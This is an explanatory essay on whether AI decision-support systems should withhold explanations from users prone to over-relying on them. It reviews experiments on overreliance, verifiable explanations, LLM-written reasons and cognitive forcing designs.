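# Withholding AI explanations from users who may over-rely on them

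## The proposal and the argument behind it

AI decision support software recommends a decision to a person, who makes the final choice. Doctors use such systems to choose between diagnoses, banks use them to sort loan applications, and some judges consult them before setting bail. Many of the systems also show an explanation, which is whatever the software gives as grounds for its recommendation, such as a list of weighted features, a highlighted patch of an X-ray, or a few sentences of reasoning. Designers hoped explanations would help people catch bad recommendations, but people often still miss them, and sometimes an explanation makes people more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

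Some researchers have therefore proposed selective transparency, which means showing explanations only to some users or in some cases. The most contentious version withholds explanations from people who seem likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

### One decision

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students cases like this one. A 68-year-old man had a heart attack five years ago. He takes his medicines and has no chest pain. His LDL cholesterol is somewhat above target, and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are far above it. The students had to choose which of five lipid-lowering drugs he should get.

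The student first answers unaided, then sees advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, such as atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%. Some students see only these percentages. Others also see a paragraph of reasoning, which is roughly that the patient is at very high risk, atorvastatin has proven benefit in such patients, and fenofibrate works better on triglycerides but less well on LDL, so atorvastatin should come first.

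A student who accepts the AI's recommendation of atorvastatin has relied on it appropriately if atorvastatin is right, and has over-relied if fenofibrate is right. A student who insists on fenofibrate when atorvastatin is right has under-relied. The AI's paragraph of reasoning is the same, and reads well, whichever drug is right.

Overreliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance has no settled definition in the literature, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), but it is commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, also requires that the user be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every recommendation without checking, and happens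 to receive only correct ones, meets the common definition but not the stricter one.

These terms all describe behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust the software and still click "accept" because the waiting room is full. The paper also distinguishes overreliance, which occurs in individual decisions, from dependence, the slow habit of letting a machine do one's thinking.

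### Counting it

Suppose an AI advises two doctors on the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit a patient, and gets 20 of them wrong.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 20% |

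Every mistake is either accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a correct one, so the number of correct decisions is 100 minus the total number of these mistakes. Any combination of the two that adds up to 20 gives the same accuracy. A doctor who accepts all 100 recommendations, including the 20 wrong ones, makes 80 correct decisions and has an overreliance rate of 100%. A doctor who rejects all 20 wrong recommendations but also rejects 20 correct ones makes 80 correct decisions too, with an overreliance rate of zero.

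*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a user who is also 70% accurate may have accepted anything from 40% to all of its recommendations. The paper also proposes a score for how well a user chooses which recommendations to accept. It places the user's accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst result possible with that number of acceptances, to 1, the best. Doctor A accepts 92 recommendations, which could have produced 72 to 88 correct decisions. A gets 80 right, which is halfway, and so scores 0.5. Doctor B accepts 68, which could have produced 48 to 88 correct decisions, and also gets 80 right, for a score of 0.8. B is the better judge of the advice but is no more accurate than A, because B overrules the AI too often.

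Anyone reading experiments on explanations should keep these two doctors in mind. A design that turned every Doctor A into a Doctor B would cut overreliance from 80% to 20%, which would look spectacular in an abstract, and not one more patient would get the right decision. It might still be worth doing if following the AI's errors hurts patients more than overruling its good advice does. But that is a separate claim, and it needs its own evidence. (With five drugs to choose from, the arithmetic is looser, since a student can reject the wrong drug and then pick another wrong one.)

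Published overreliance rates also differ in which cases they count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three labelling schemes in use. Ten studies used a scheme that counts it as overreliance when a user starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and keeps it. Another ten used a scheme that excludes this case. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, exclude it because when user and AI already agree, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They count only cases where exactly one of the two was right at the start, and define overreliance as giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Under the third and rarest scheme, switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

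The choice of scheme can change the measured rate a lot. Suppose Doctor A would have made the AI's mistake unaided in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong. A accepts the AI's answer in all 10 of those and in 6 of the others. The plain rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, while the rate among disagreements is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The plain rate has the practical advantage that researchers can compute it even when users never give their own answer first.

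### The person deciding and the person decided about

None of this counting has involved the man with the high triglycerides. He is the affected person, the one the decision is about, and the student is the decision-maker. The affected person is the applicant in lending and the defendant in a bail hearing, where the decision-makers are the loan officer and the judge, respectively.

A doctor wants an explanation to decide whether to follow the AI's advice, while a patient may want one to understand what is happening to him, to consent to it, or to object. In principle, an explanation could be withheld from the doctor and still given to the patient. In practice, patients mostly hear reasons from their doctors, who can't pass on explanations they haven't seen.

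Proposals for selective transparency concern decision-makers, while many of the familiar arguments for transparency concern the people affected by decisions. A conclusion about one group doesn't necessarily apply to the other. A patient's claim to reasons doesn't show that the doctor's screen must display them at the moment of choice, and the patient could still have that claim even if doctors chose better without the explanation. The distinction doesn't help when one person fills both roles, as when someone types their own symptoms into a symptom checker.

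### Selecting what, and for whom

A system can withhold explanations by user or by case. Khanna and colleagues propose explaining only to doctors whose diagnostic accuracy is below the median, which withholds explanations from the more skilled half. They also consider giving every doctor explanations, but only when the AI's confidence passes a high threshold.

Selection by content gives everyone an explanation but trims what is in it. For example, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) includes explanations that present only the few features that separate one case from a comparable one. Selection by timing changes when the explanation appears, which is easy to get wrong. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, participants liked badly timed adaptive explanations less than ones that were always on. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason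 (2025) combine selection by user with selection by timing. They vary the support according to how much the user trusts the AI at that moment.

Khanna and colleagues call the ideal "strategic silence", meaning that explanations are withheld when they would mislead. Doing this perfectly would require a system that can detect when its recommendation is wrong, and such a system should not make that recommendation at all. They therefore treat the perfect version as a theoretical benchmark. Real proposals have to use proxies such as the AI's confidence, the user's track record or the user's reported trust, and relying on any of them will sometimes mean withholding a helpful explanation or showing a misleading one.

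Withholding an explanation is also more restrictive than delaying it, shortening it or keeping it behind a button, all of which still let the user have it.

Withholding an explanation differs from withholding a recommendation. A student who gets no reasoning still sees "atorvastatin 70%" and can over-rely on it, but when an AI abstains, there is no recommendation to over-rely on. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines abstention. Users who considered themselves experts stayed willing to engage with an AI that advised only some of the time, while other users' engagement declined. This is not evidence about missing explanations, though it does show that withholding advice can affect two groups of users differently.

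### Vulnerable to what?

People who want to protect "vulnerable" users from explanations may have any of five things in mind.

One risk factor for overreliance is low motivation to think. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues list a low score among the factors that make overreliance more likely. Another risk factor is low skill, because a user who could not have solved the case alone has little to check the AI's reasoning against. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research that divided users by skill, comparing primary care physicians with non-experts who tried to spot skin disease in images.

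High trust differs from the other meanings of vulnerability because it can change quickly. By this definition, a doctor can be vulnerable on one case but not on a later one, after seeing the AI make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose a series of cases with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it out of ten after each one. In cases where the doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

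Time pressure is more a feature of the situation than of the person. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who aren't particularly inclined to trust a machine may still accept its output unchecked when a task demands more time or attention than they have. Finally, the everyday sense of the word refers to disability or age, which has no fixed connection with how someone weighs advice. A blind loan officer may be unable to use an explanation presented as a bar chart, so she needs a version that works with her screen reader.

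These meanings apply to different people. A senior cardiologist at the end of a night shift may be highly skilled and enjoy hard problems but have only ninety seconds per patient. A second-year student with a free afternoon has the time and motivation but lacks the knowledge. A rule that withholds explanations from people with low need for cognition would affect neither of them. The rule that Khanna and colleagues propose would withhold explanations from the cardiologist. A rule based on time pressure would do the same, but for an unrelated reason and only until the shift ended.

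A more direct option is to define vulnerable users as those who actually over-rely. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) gives this some support, because each participant's overreliance rate stayed stable through the study, while personality questionnaires, including need for cognition, were only marginally related to it. The drawback is that the system has to observe a person's mistakes before it can classify that person.

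### The argument

The case for withholding explanations from vulnerable users, whichever meaning one picks, needs five premises.

1. Explanations raise overreliance in some users.
2. Designers can identify those users.
3. Withholding explanations helps those users more than other designs would.
4. Nobody has a right to the explanation that the system withholds.
5. The resulting differences between users are fair and do not weaken oversight.

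If all five hold, designers should withhold explanations from those users.

Premise 1 is modest, since it can be true even if explanations help most people, and even if they help on average. An experiment that reports only averages can support it, because average overreliance cannot rise unless at least one person's does. But such an experiment cannot refute it, because some users' overreliance may have risen even if the average stayed flat or fell.

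Premise 2 requires that vulnerable users can be identified before the decision, with tolerably few errors, and by a measure of the kind of vulnerability described in premise 1. If explanations mislead people who are in a hurry, a test of medical knowledge will identify the wrong people. Khanna and colleagues suggest estimating skill from past performance or certification, and accept that tracking performance would mean changing privacy rules.

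Premise 3 compares withholding explanations with several alternatives. It is easy to argue by accident for only the weaker claim that users do better with no explanation than with a standard one. Withholding must also work better than shorter explanations, explanations on request, and cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think at the moment of decision, for example by requiring their own answer first. The premise also needs a definition of "helps", because Doctor A's change into Doctor B would be a large improvement on one measure and no improvement on the other.

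Premise 4 is that either the decision-maker or the affected person might have a legal or ethical claim to an explanation. Premise 5 concerns what happens when two people in the same job see different screens. Institutions keep a human in the loop largely so that someone can overrule the AI when it is wrong, and a reviewer who can't see the AI's reasons has less information for deciding when to do that.

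Without premise 2, a designer could still select by case, which requires no judgment about the user. Selection by content or timing would remain possible without premise 3. Losing premise 4 would do the most damage to the proposal. If a doctor or a patient has a right to the explanation, a gain in accuracy does not cancel that right, and a defender of withholding would have to argue that accuracy outweighs it.

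## When explanations increase overreliance and when they reduce it

Premise 1 is that explanations raise overreliance in some users. Researchers have two main accounts of why this might happen. One is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and accept its advice without examining the reasons. The other is that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they would gain, and often decide not to check.

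The two accounts lead to different designs. If people mostly react to the presence of an explanation, any explanation risks increasing overreliance. If they mostly react to the effort of checking it, the risk comes from explanations that are hard to check, and an easily checked one could help them catch more of the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

Before 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people working alone could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time. Anything that made participants follow that AI more often, including blind trust,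 would have raised their scores.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the rest answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

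Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, participants got 89% right with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw highlights. But on beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations led to better decisions when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases. On book reviews, however, participants with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most people. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's mistakes and start to ignore its advice.

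Hardly anyone seems to have used the explanations to check the AI. When the researchers coded several hundred participants' descriptions of how they had worked, only 5% mentioned doing so.

This fits the idea that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, but doesn't prove it, since they might instead have read the reasons and found them convincing. Explanations with no content are a cleaner test. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 experiment in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. However, that experiment measured trust, and people can trust a system more without accepting more of its mistakes.

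### Explanations as a way to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues accepted that explanations had mostly failed to reduce overreliance, but denied that the failure was inevitable. In their view people choose, not always consciously, between engaging with the task and relying on the AI, and they pick whichever seems the better deal. Vasconcelos and colleagues put the model in words. Its simplest mathematical form is that a user checks the advice when

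*p* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, in the user's eyes, that the AI is wrong, *g* is the gain from catching the error, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose a letting agent asks an AI whether a tenant may end a lease early, and the AI answers yes. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance the answer is wrong, and expects that catching a mistake now would save 30 minutes later. A check is therefore worthwhile only if it takes at most 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes. Reading the whole lease would take 20 minutes, so without an explanation the agent accepts the answer.

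If the AI also quotes the relevant clause and gives its page number, the agent can look it up in one minute. That is less than six, so the agent checks and will notice if the AI has misread the clause. But if the AI instead adds a paragraph about how leases of this kind usually let tenants leave after a year, the agent still has to spend 20 minutes reading this lease to find out what it allows, and so skips the check.

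The competence account fits the same inequality, because an explanation can change *p* as well as *c*. If the agent reads the fluent paragraph and concludes that the chance of error is only 2%, checking is worth just 36 seconds, and the agent would no longer look up even a quoted clause. An explanation can make checking quicker and also make it seem less necessary. Overreliance falls if the first effect is larger and rises if the second is.

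The model also implies that as an AI system's errors become rarer, checking helps less often, so a sensible user checks less and accepts a larger share of the errors that remain.

### The maze experiments

To test the model, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because they could control the difficulty. Participants had to identify the true exit from four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The standard explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it would discover the mistake.

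The five studies had 731 participants in total, all crowd workers. The numbers below add up to more than that because the second and third studies reused data from earlier ones.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of maze (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance on hard mazes, with no clear effect on easy or medium ones |
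| Highlighted route or written directions | 340 | Less overreliance with the highlighted route, on medium and hard mazes |
| How obvious the explanation made a mistake | 286 | No overreliance at all with the most obvious version |
| Reward of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger reward |
| Pay that people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | They gave up more on medium than on easy mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions |

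The results for maze size fit the model. A person can solve an easy maze at a glance, so a highlighted route saves almost no effort, but on a 50×50 maze it replaces a long search with a short check. Accuracy also rose on the hard mazes, so the explanations did more than turn Doctor A into Doctor B.

The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. They neither reduced nor increased overreliance compared with giving no explanation. The lack of an increase counts against the competence account, in which the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust an AI and so over-rely on it. This isn't strong evidence, though, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might affect trust. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions"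 and did not reveal its accuracy.

In the most obvious version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that how much people over-rely depends on the design.

The reward study shows that *g* matters too, but money can't be the only motive. Participants in the first study earned no bonus for correct answers, and the highlighted route still reduced their overreliance on hard mazes. Presumably they wanted to be right, and a few said they enjoyed the puzzles.

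The researchers also found no sign that need for cognition, the taste for effortful thinking, changed the effect on hard mazes. An exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that explanations made less difference to people with higher scores. If so, easily checked explanations may matter most to people with lower scores, from whom some designers would withhold them.

These explanations were unusually helpful, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible error, which real systems seldom provide. The stakes were also low. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. For people that busy, even a short check may take too long.

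### What makes an explanation easy to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) generalises the finding from the mazes, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. It matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer, because a doctor or loan officer is trying to find out if the answer is right, and a faithful account of bad reasoning may look sensible.

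The paper sorts 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, only three had teams that beat both partners, and those teams did so without explanations as well. However, the paper sorted the results after they were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment. The pattern is also in overall performance, which doesn't directly show how many wrong recommendations people accepted.

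Small changes to a task can decide whether an explanation helps. A highlighted route is enough to confirm that a maze has a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to the AI's choice proves very little, because the user would still have to find the routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest route to all three would solve that. (These are the paper's predictions, and it did not test them.)

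An explanation may also let a user verify a "yes" but not a "no". A valid path through a maze proves that there is a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, an AI can support "yes, the tenant may leave early" by quoting a clause, but if it says "no, there is no such clause", the agent has to check the whole lease.

Most explanations in the research literature list or highlight what influenced the AI's answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is right. An AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, when the reviewer later calls the film terrible. A user would have to read the whole review to find the mistake. Occasionally a highlight exposes a mistake, such as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But an AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so a user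 who rejects every answer with a bad explanation will reject some correct ones.

Some decisions can't really be verified when they are made. No explanation can show a judge what a defendant will do if released on bail. Medical advice often falls between these decisions and ones that are easy to verify. A student who knows the drug trials can easily assess the claim that atorvastatin has proven benefit in very-high-risk patients, but a student who doesn't know them can only take it on trust. The same explanation can therefore help one reader check the advice and lead another to accept it without thinking.

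### Written explanations from language models

The studies behind these theories mostly used highlights, lists of features or short arguments written by people. Language models now write a paragraph of reasons by default, and newer experiments have tested whether this changes the results.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Unlike the workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants did not find out whether their own answers were right.

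| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made participants more likely to accept advice, by 11 percentage points when the answer was right and about 5 when it was wrong. Some participants treated the presence of an explanation as a signal, since 28 wrote that they had gone against Theta's advice when it gave no explanation.

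Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. A link makes an answer easier to check, as the effort account requires, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. Most people who clicked still stuck with the wrong answer. Clicking was voluntary, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect who chose to click.

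Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent and 83.3% when they were consistent. Much like the blue line in the maze, a contradiction lets readers see that something is wrong without outside knowledge. However, Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which appeared in the explanations for only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

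*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that leave users little to verify. Its 320 participants read a few facts about a person and guessed whether that person's income was above a threshold, or whether a student had passed a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not significantly change in any group. An exploratory analysis suggests that many of the additional predictions people accepted were wrong. Making the explanations more persuasive did not increase acceptance further, and the extreme versions may have put people off.

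*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more, but they got no better at spotting its errors. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, following it more could increase both accuracy and overreliance. For example, if an explanation leads someone to accept eight more yes-or-no recommendations, six right and two wrong, that person makes four more correct decisions overall but also over-relies on the AI in two more cases.

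Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the AI more, even though it was no more accurate in those cases. When the verdicts disagreed, people followed it as much as before. This seems to fit the competence account, with people taking agreement as a sign that the AI was competent.

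*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for explanations. The study again used LSAT questions, with an AI that was right on six out of ten. When the AI was wrong, students who saw only its answers corrected it 27.5% of the time, while students who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 did so 47.5% of the time. When the AI was right, explanations raised acceptance of its answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. Designers had hoped for both improvements, which together raised students' overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%.

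The same explanations might have worked because the reader could follow the argument line by line and find the faulty step. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem. Short expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment led to a lower accuracy of 55.5%. However, each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably an error.

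Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which students had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Written explanations gave no significant gain over the AI's answer alone. In a separate study, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37% to 50% and then to 49%. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which had not improved their accuracy. The puzzles and the LSAT questions used different AI models, so the difference in results may be partly due to the quality of the explanations as well as the task.

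A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that, on average, explanations added nothing to the benefit of seeing the AI's prediction. Marusich and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both still cite it, and no newer meta-analysis combines these experiments. The 2022 analysis came out before language models made written explanations routine. Its average of zero is also compatible with the results of both the beer-review and hard-maze experiments.

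### What this means for premise 1

The evidence supports a narrower form of Premise 1. Some explanations raise average overreliance on some tasks, so they raise it in some users. The clearest cases are explanations that sound convincing but don't make the AI's answer easier to check. Users' knowledge, time and motivation also affect how much effort checking takes and whether it seems worthwhile. But most of these experiments report only averages, so they don't show whose overreliance rose.

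A user's vulnerability to overreliance can therefore vary with how an answer is explained, so a designer cannot measure it once and apply the result everywhere. The same person may accept a bad answer when it is explained with written directions but reject it when the route is highlighted in blue.

These experiments give a rough idea of what withholding explanations would do, because some participants saw none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, removing the explanation from an answer without sources would have reduced acceptance of wrong answers only from 82.8% to 78.2%, and acceptance of right answers by 11 points. On Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, it would have lowered students' accuracy by 24 points. Withholding might still work better for a well-chosen group of users, but that depends on identifying them and on whether an explanation they could check would help them more.

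## Cognitive forcing and the users it helps most

An easily checked explanation helps only people who check it, and many don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never clicked on a source. Cognitive forcing is meant to solve this by making people think as they decide. It is the most direct alternative to withholding explanations, because it targets the same overreliance and lets everyone keep the explanation.

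The researchers who introduced cognitive forcing to AI support also divided their participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Later papers often cite their finding that forcing helped participants with a high need for cognition most. That finding is weaker than it sounds, and the participants who seemed to benefit less were not the ones who over-relied most.

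### From diagnosis to AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine. Many diagnostic errors come from doctors who know enough to get the case right but put the information together badly. One explanation comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people make most decisions by fast thinking, which is automatic and relies on rules of thumb, and only occasionally switch to slow thinking, which is deliberate and takes effort. Fast thinking often works well, and much of a doctor's expertise consists of recognising familiar illnesses quickly. But it fails in predictable ways, such as when a rare illness looks like a common one.

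Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, wrote about cognitive forcing strategies for clinical decisions in 2003. These strategies interrupt doctors while they are making a decision, for example with a checklist, a compulsory pause or a request to rule out an alternative. Teaching doctors about bias, by contrast, is meant to improve their future decisions. A doctor who has seen thirty cases of flu this week may assume the next patient has flu before examining them. A past lecture on bias probably won't help her at that moment, but a form that requires her to rule out pneumonia first might. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of diagnosis have found interruption more effective than teaching.

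Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people with an AI adviser also think fast, forming a general view of how good the AI is and following or ignoring it accordingly instead of working through each explanation. Cognitive forcing should disrupt that habit. In the cost-benefit terms of Vasconcelos and colleagues, it makes people put in some of the effort of thinking whether they want to or not.

The analogy with medicine isn't perfect, because the flu form protects the doctor from her own first idea. Asking for her answer before showing the AI's protects her from the AI's idea, but it does so by asking for her first idea, which may be just as hasty.

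### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on 199 American crowd workers. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten.

A simulated AI suggested an answer, identifying the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had always overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Given salmon, rice and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. A participant who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that the rice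 was missing.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs held both back for a while:

- **On demand:** participants had to click a button to see them.
- **Update:** participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

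Other participants had no AI. Everyone worked through two blocks of questions, usually with a different design in each. Each block had a practice question followed by twelve questions that counted, and the AI was wrong on three of the twelve.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
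| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| Chose correctly, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct choices on questions the AI got wrong. But people without AI did much better on those questions because they had no bad advice to follow.

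Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the total by almost five. Participants must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they accepted its correct choices about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing, though these figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded and adjusted. Forcing therefore did something like turning Doctor A into Doctor B, on a smaller scale. But participants also became better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more suspicious of all advice, since the gap between their acceptance of the two grew from about 8 points to 19.

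The results were weaker for complete answers, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, participants gave a correct complete answer 3% of the time with the ordinary designs and 9% with forcing. Acceptance of the AI's wrong complete answers fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show which one to use. It also doesn't show how much thinking any of them caused, since a participant can click a button immediately or spend 30 seconds looking at a phone.

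The lower participants rated a system for liking and trust, the better they did when its advice was wrong. They also did better on those questions if they found the task difficult. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, reported this as participants disliking the forcing designs, which overstates the difference in average ratings. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the ordinary designs 3.78 out of 5 and the forcing designs 3.62, which was not a significant difference, although they did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The link between liking and performance may also partly reflect differences between participants, because someone who distrusts an AI from the start will probably accept fewer of its mistakes and rate it lower, whatever the design.

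### The split by need for cognition

In earlier research, people with a high need for cognition sought more information and processed it more deeply, while those with a low need for cognition relied more on surface cues, such as whether a source seemed authoritative. The latter might therefore over-rely more on an AI. Buçinca and colleagues measured their participants' need for cognition with a four-item questionnaire and split them into high and low groups at the median score.

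| Choice of ingredient when the AI was wrong | High, ordinary | High, forcing | Low, ordinary | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose correctly | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

Overreliance fell significantly in the group with a high need for cognition but not in the group with a low need. The share of correct complete answers also rose significantly in the high group, from 2% to 11%, but not in the low group, where it went from 3% to 6%. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing had mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition, and warned that it might create an intervention-generated inequality, a gap that widens because an intervention helps the better-off group more.

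But the low group over-relied less with the ordinary designs, accepting the AI's wrong choice 50% of the time, compared with 77% in the high group. They were no better at finding the right ingredient, because they made many mistakes of their own. They also seem to have used good advice less, accepting about 57% of the AI's correct choices, by the same calculation as before, compared with about 85% in the high group. Withholding explanations only from people with a low need for cognition would therefore have missed the people who over-relied most.

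The low group may have known less about food or taken less care. The researchers removed people who chose an ingredient that wasn't on the plate on more than 55% of questions, so someone who did this on half of them would have stayed in. With ten ingredients to choose from, a random click rarely lands on the AI's choice, so a person who clicks at random will seldom over-rely and doesn't need protection from persuasive explanations.

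The evidence that forcing helped one group more than the other is also weak. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the four averages as independent, gives this 7-point difference a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The gains in correct choices of ingredient were more similar, at 21 and 17 points, and both were significant. The strongest evidence for a real difference comes from the complete answers, where the high group gained 9 points and the low group 3, but by the same calculation that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. To show that forcing works better for one group, researchers need to test the difference between the effects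 directly, usually with many more people than they need to detect each effect.

The experiment provides even less evidence about withholding explanations. Every design with an AI included an explanation, so nobody saw a recommendation alone. The results therefore cannot show whether the low group would have done better or worse without explanations.

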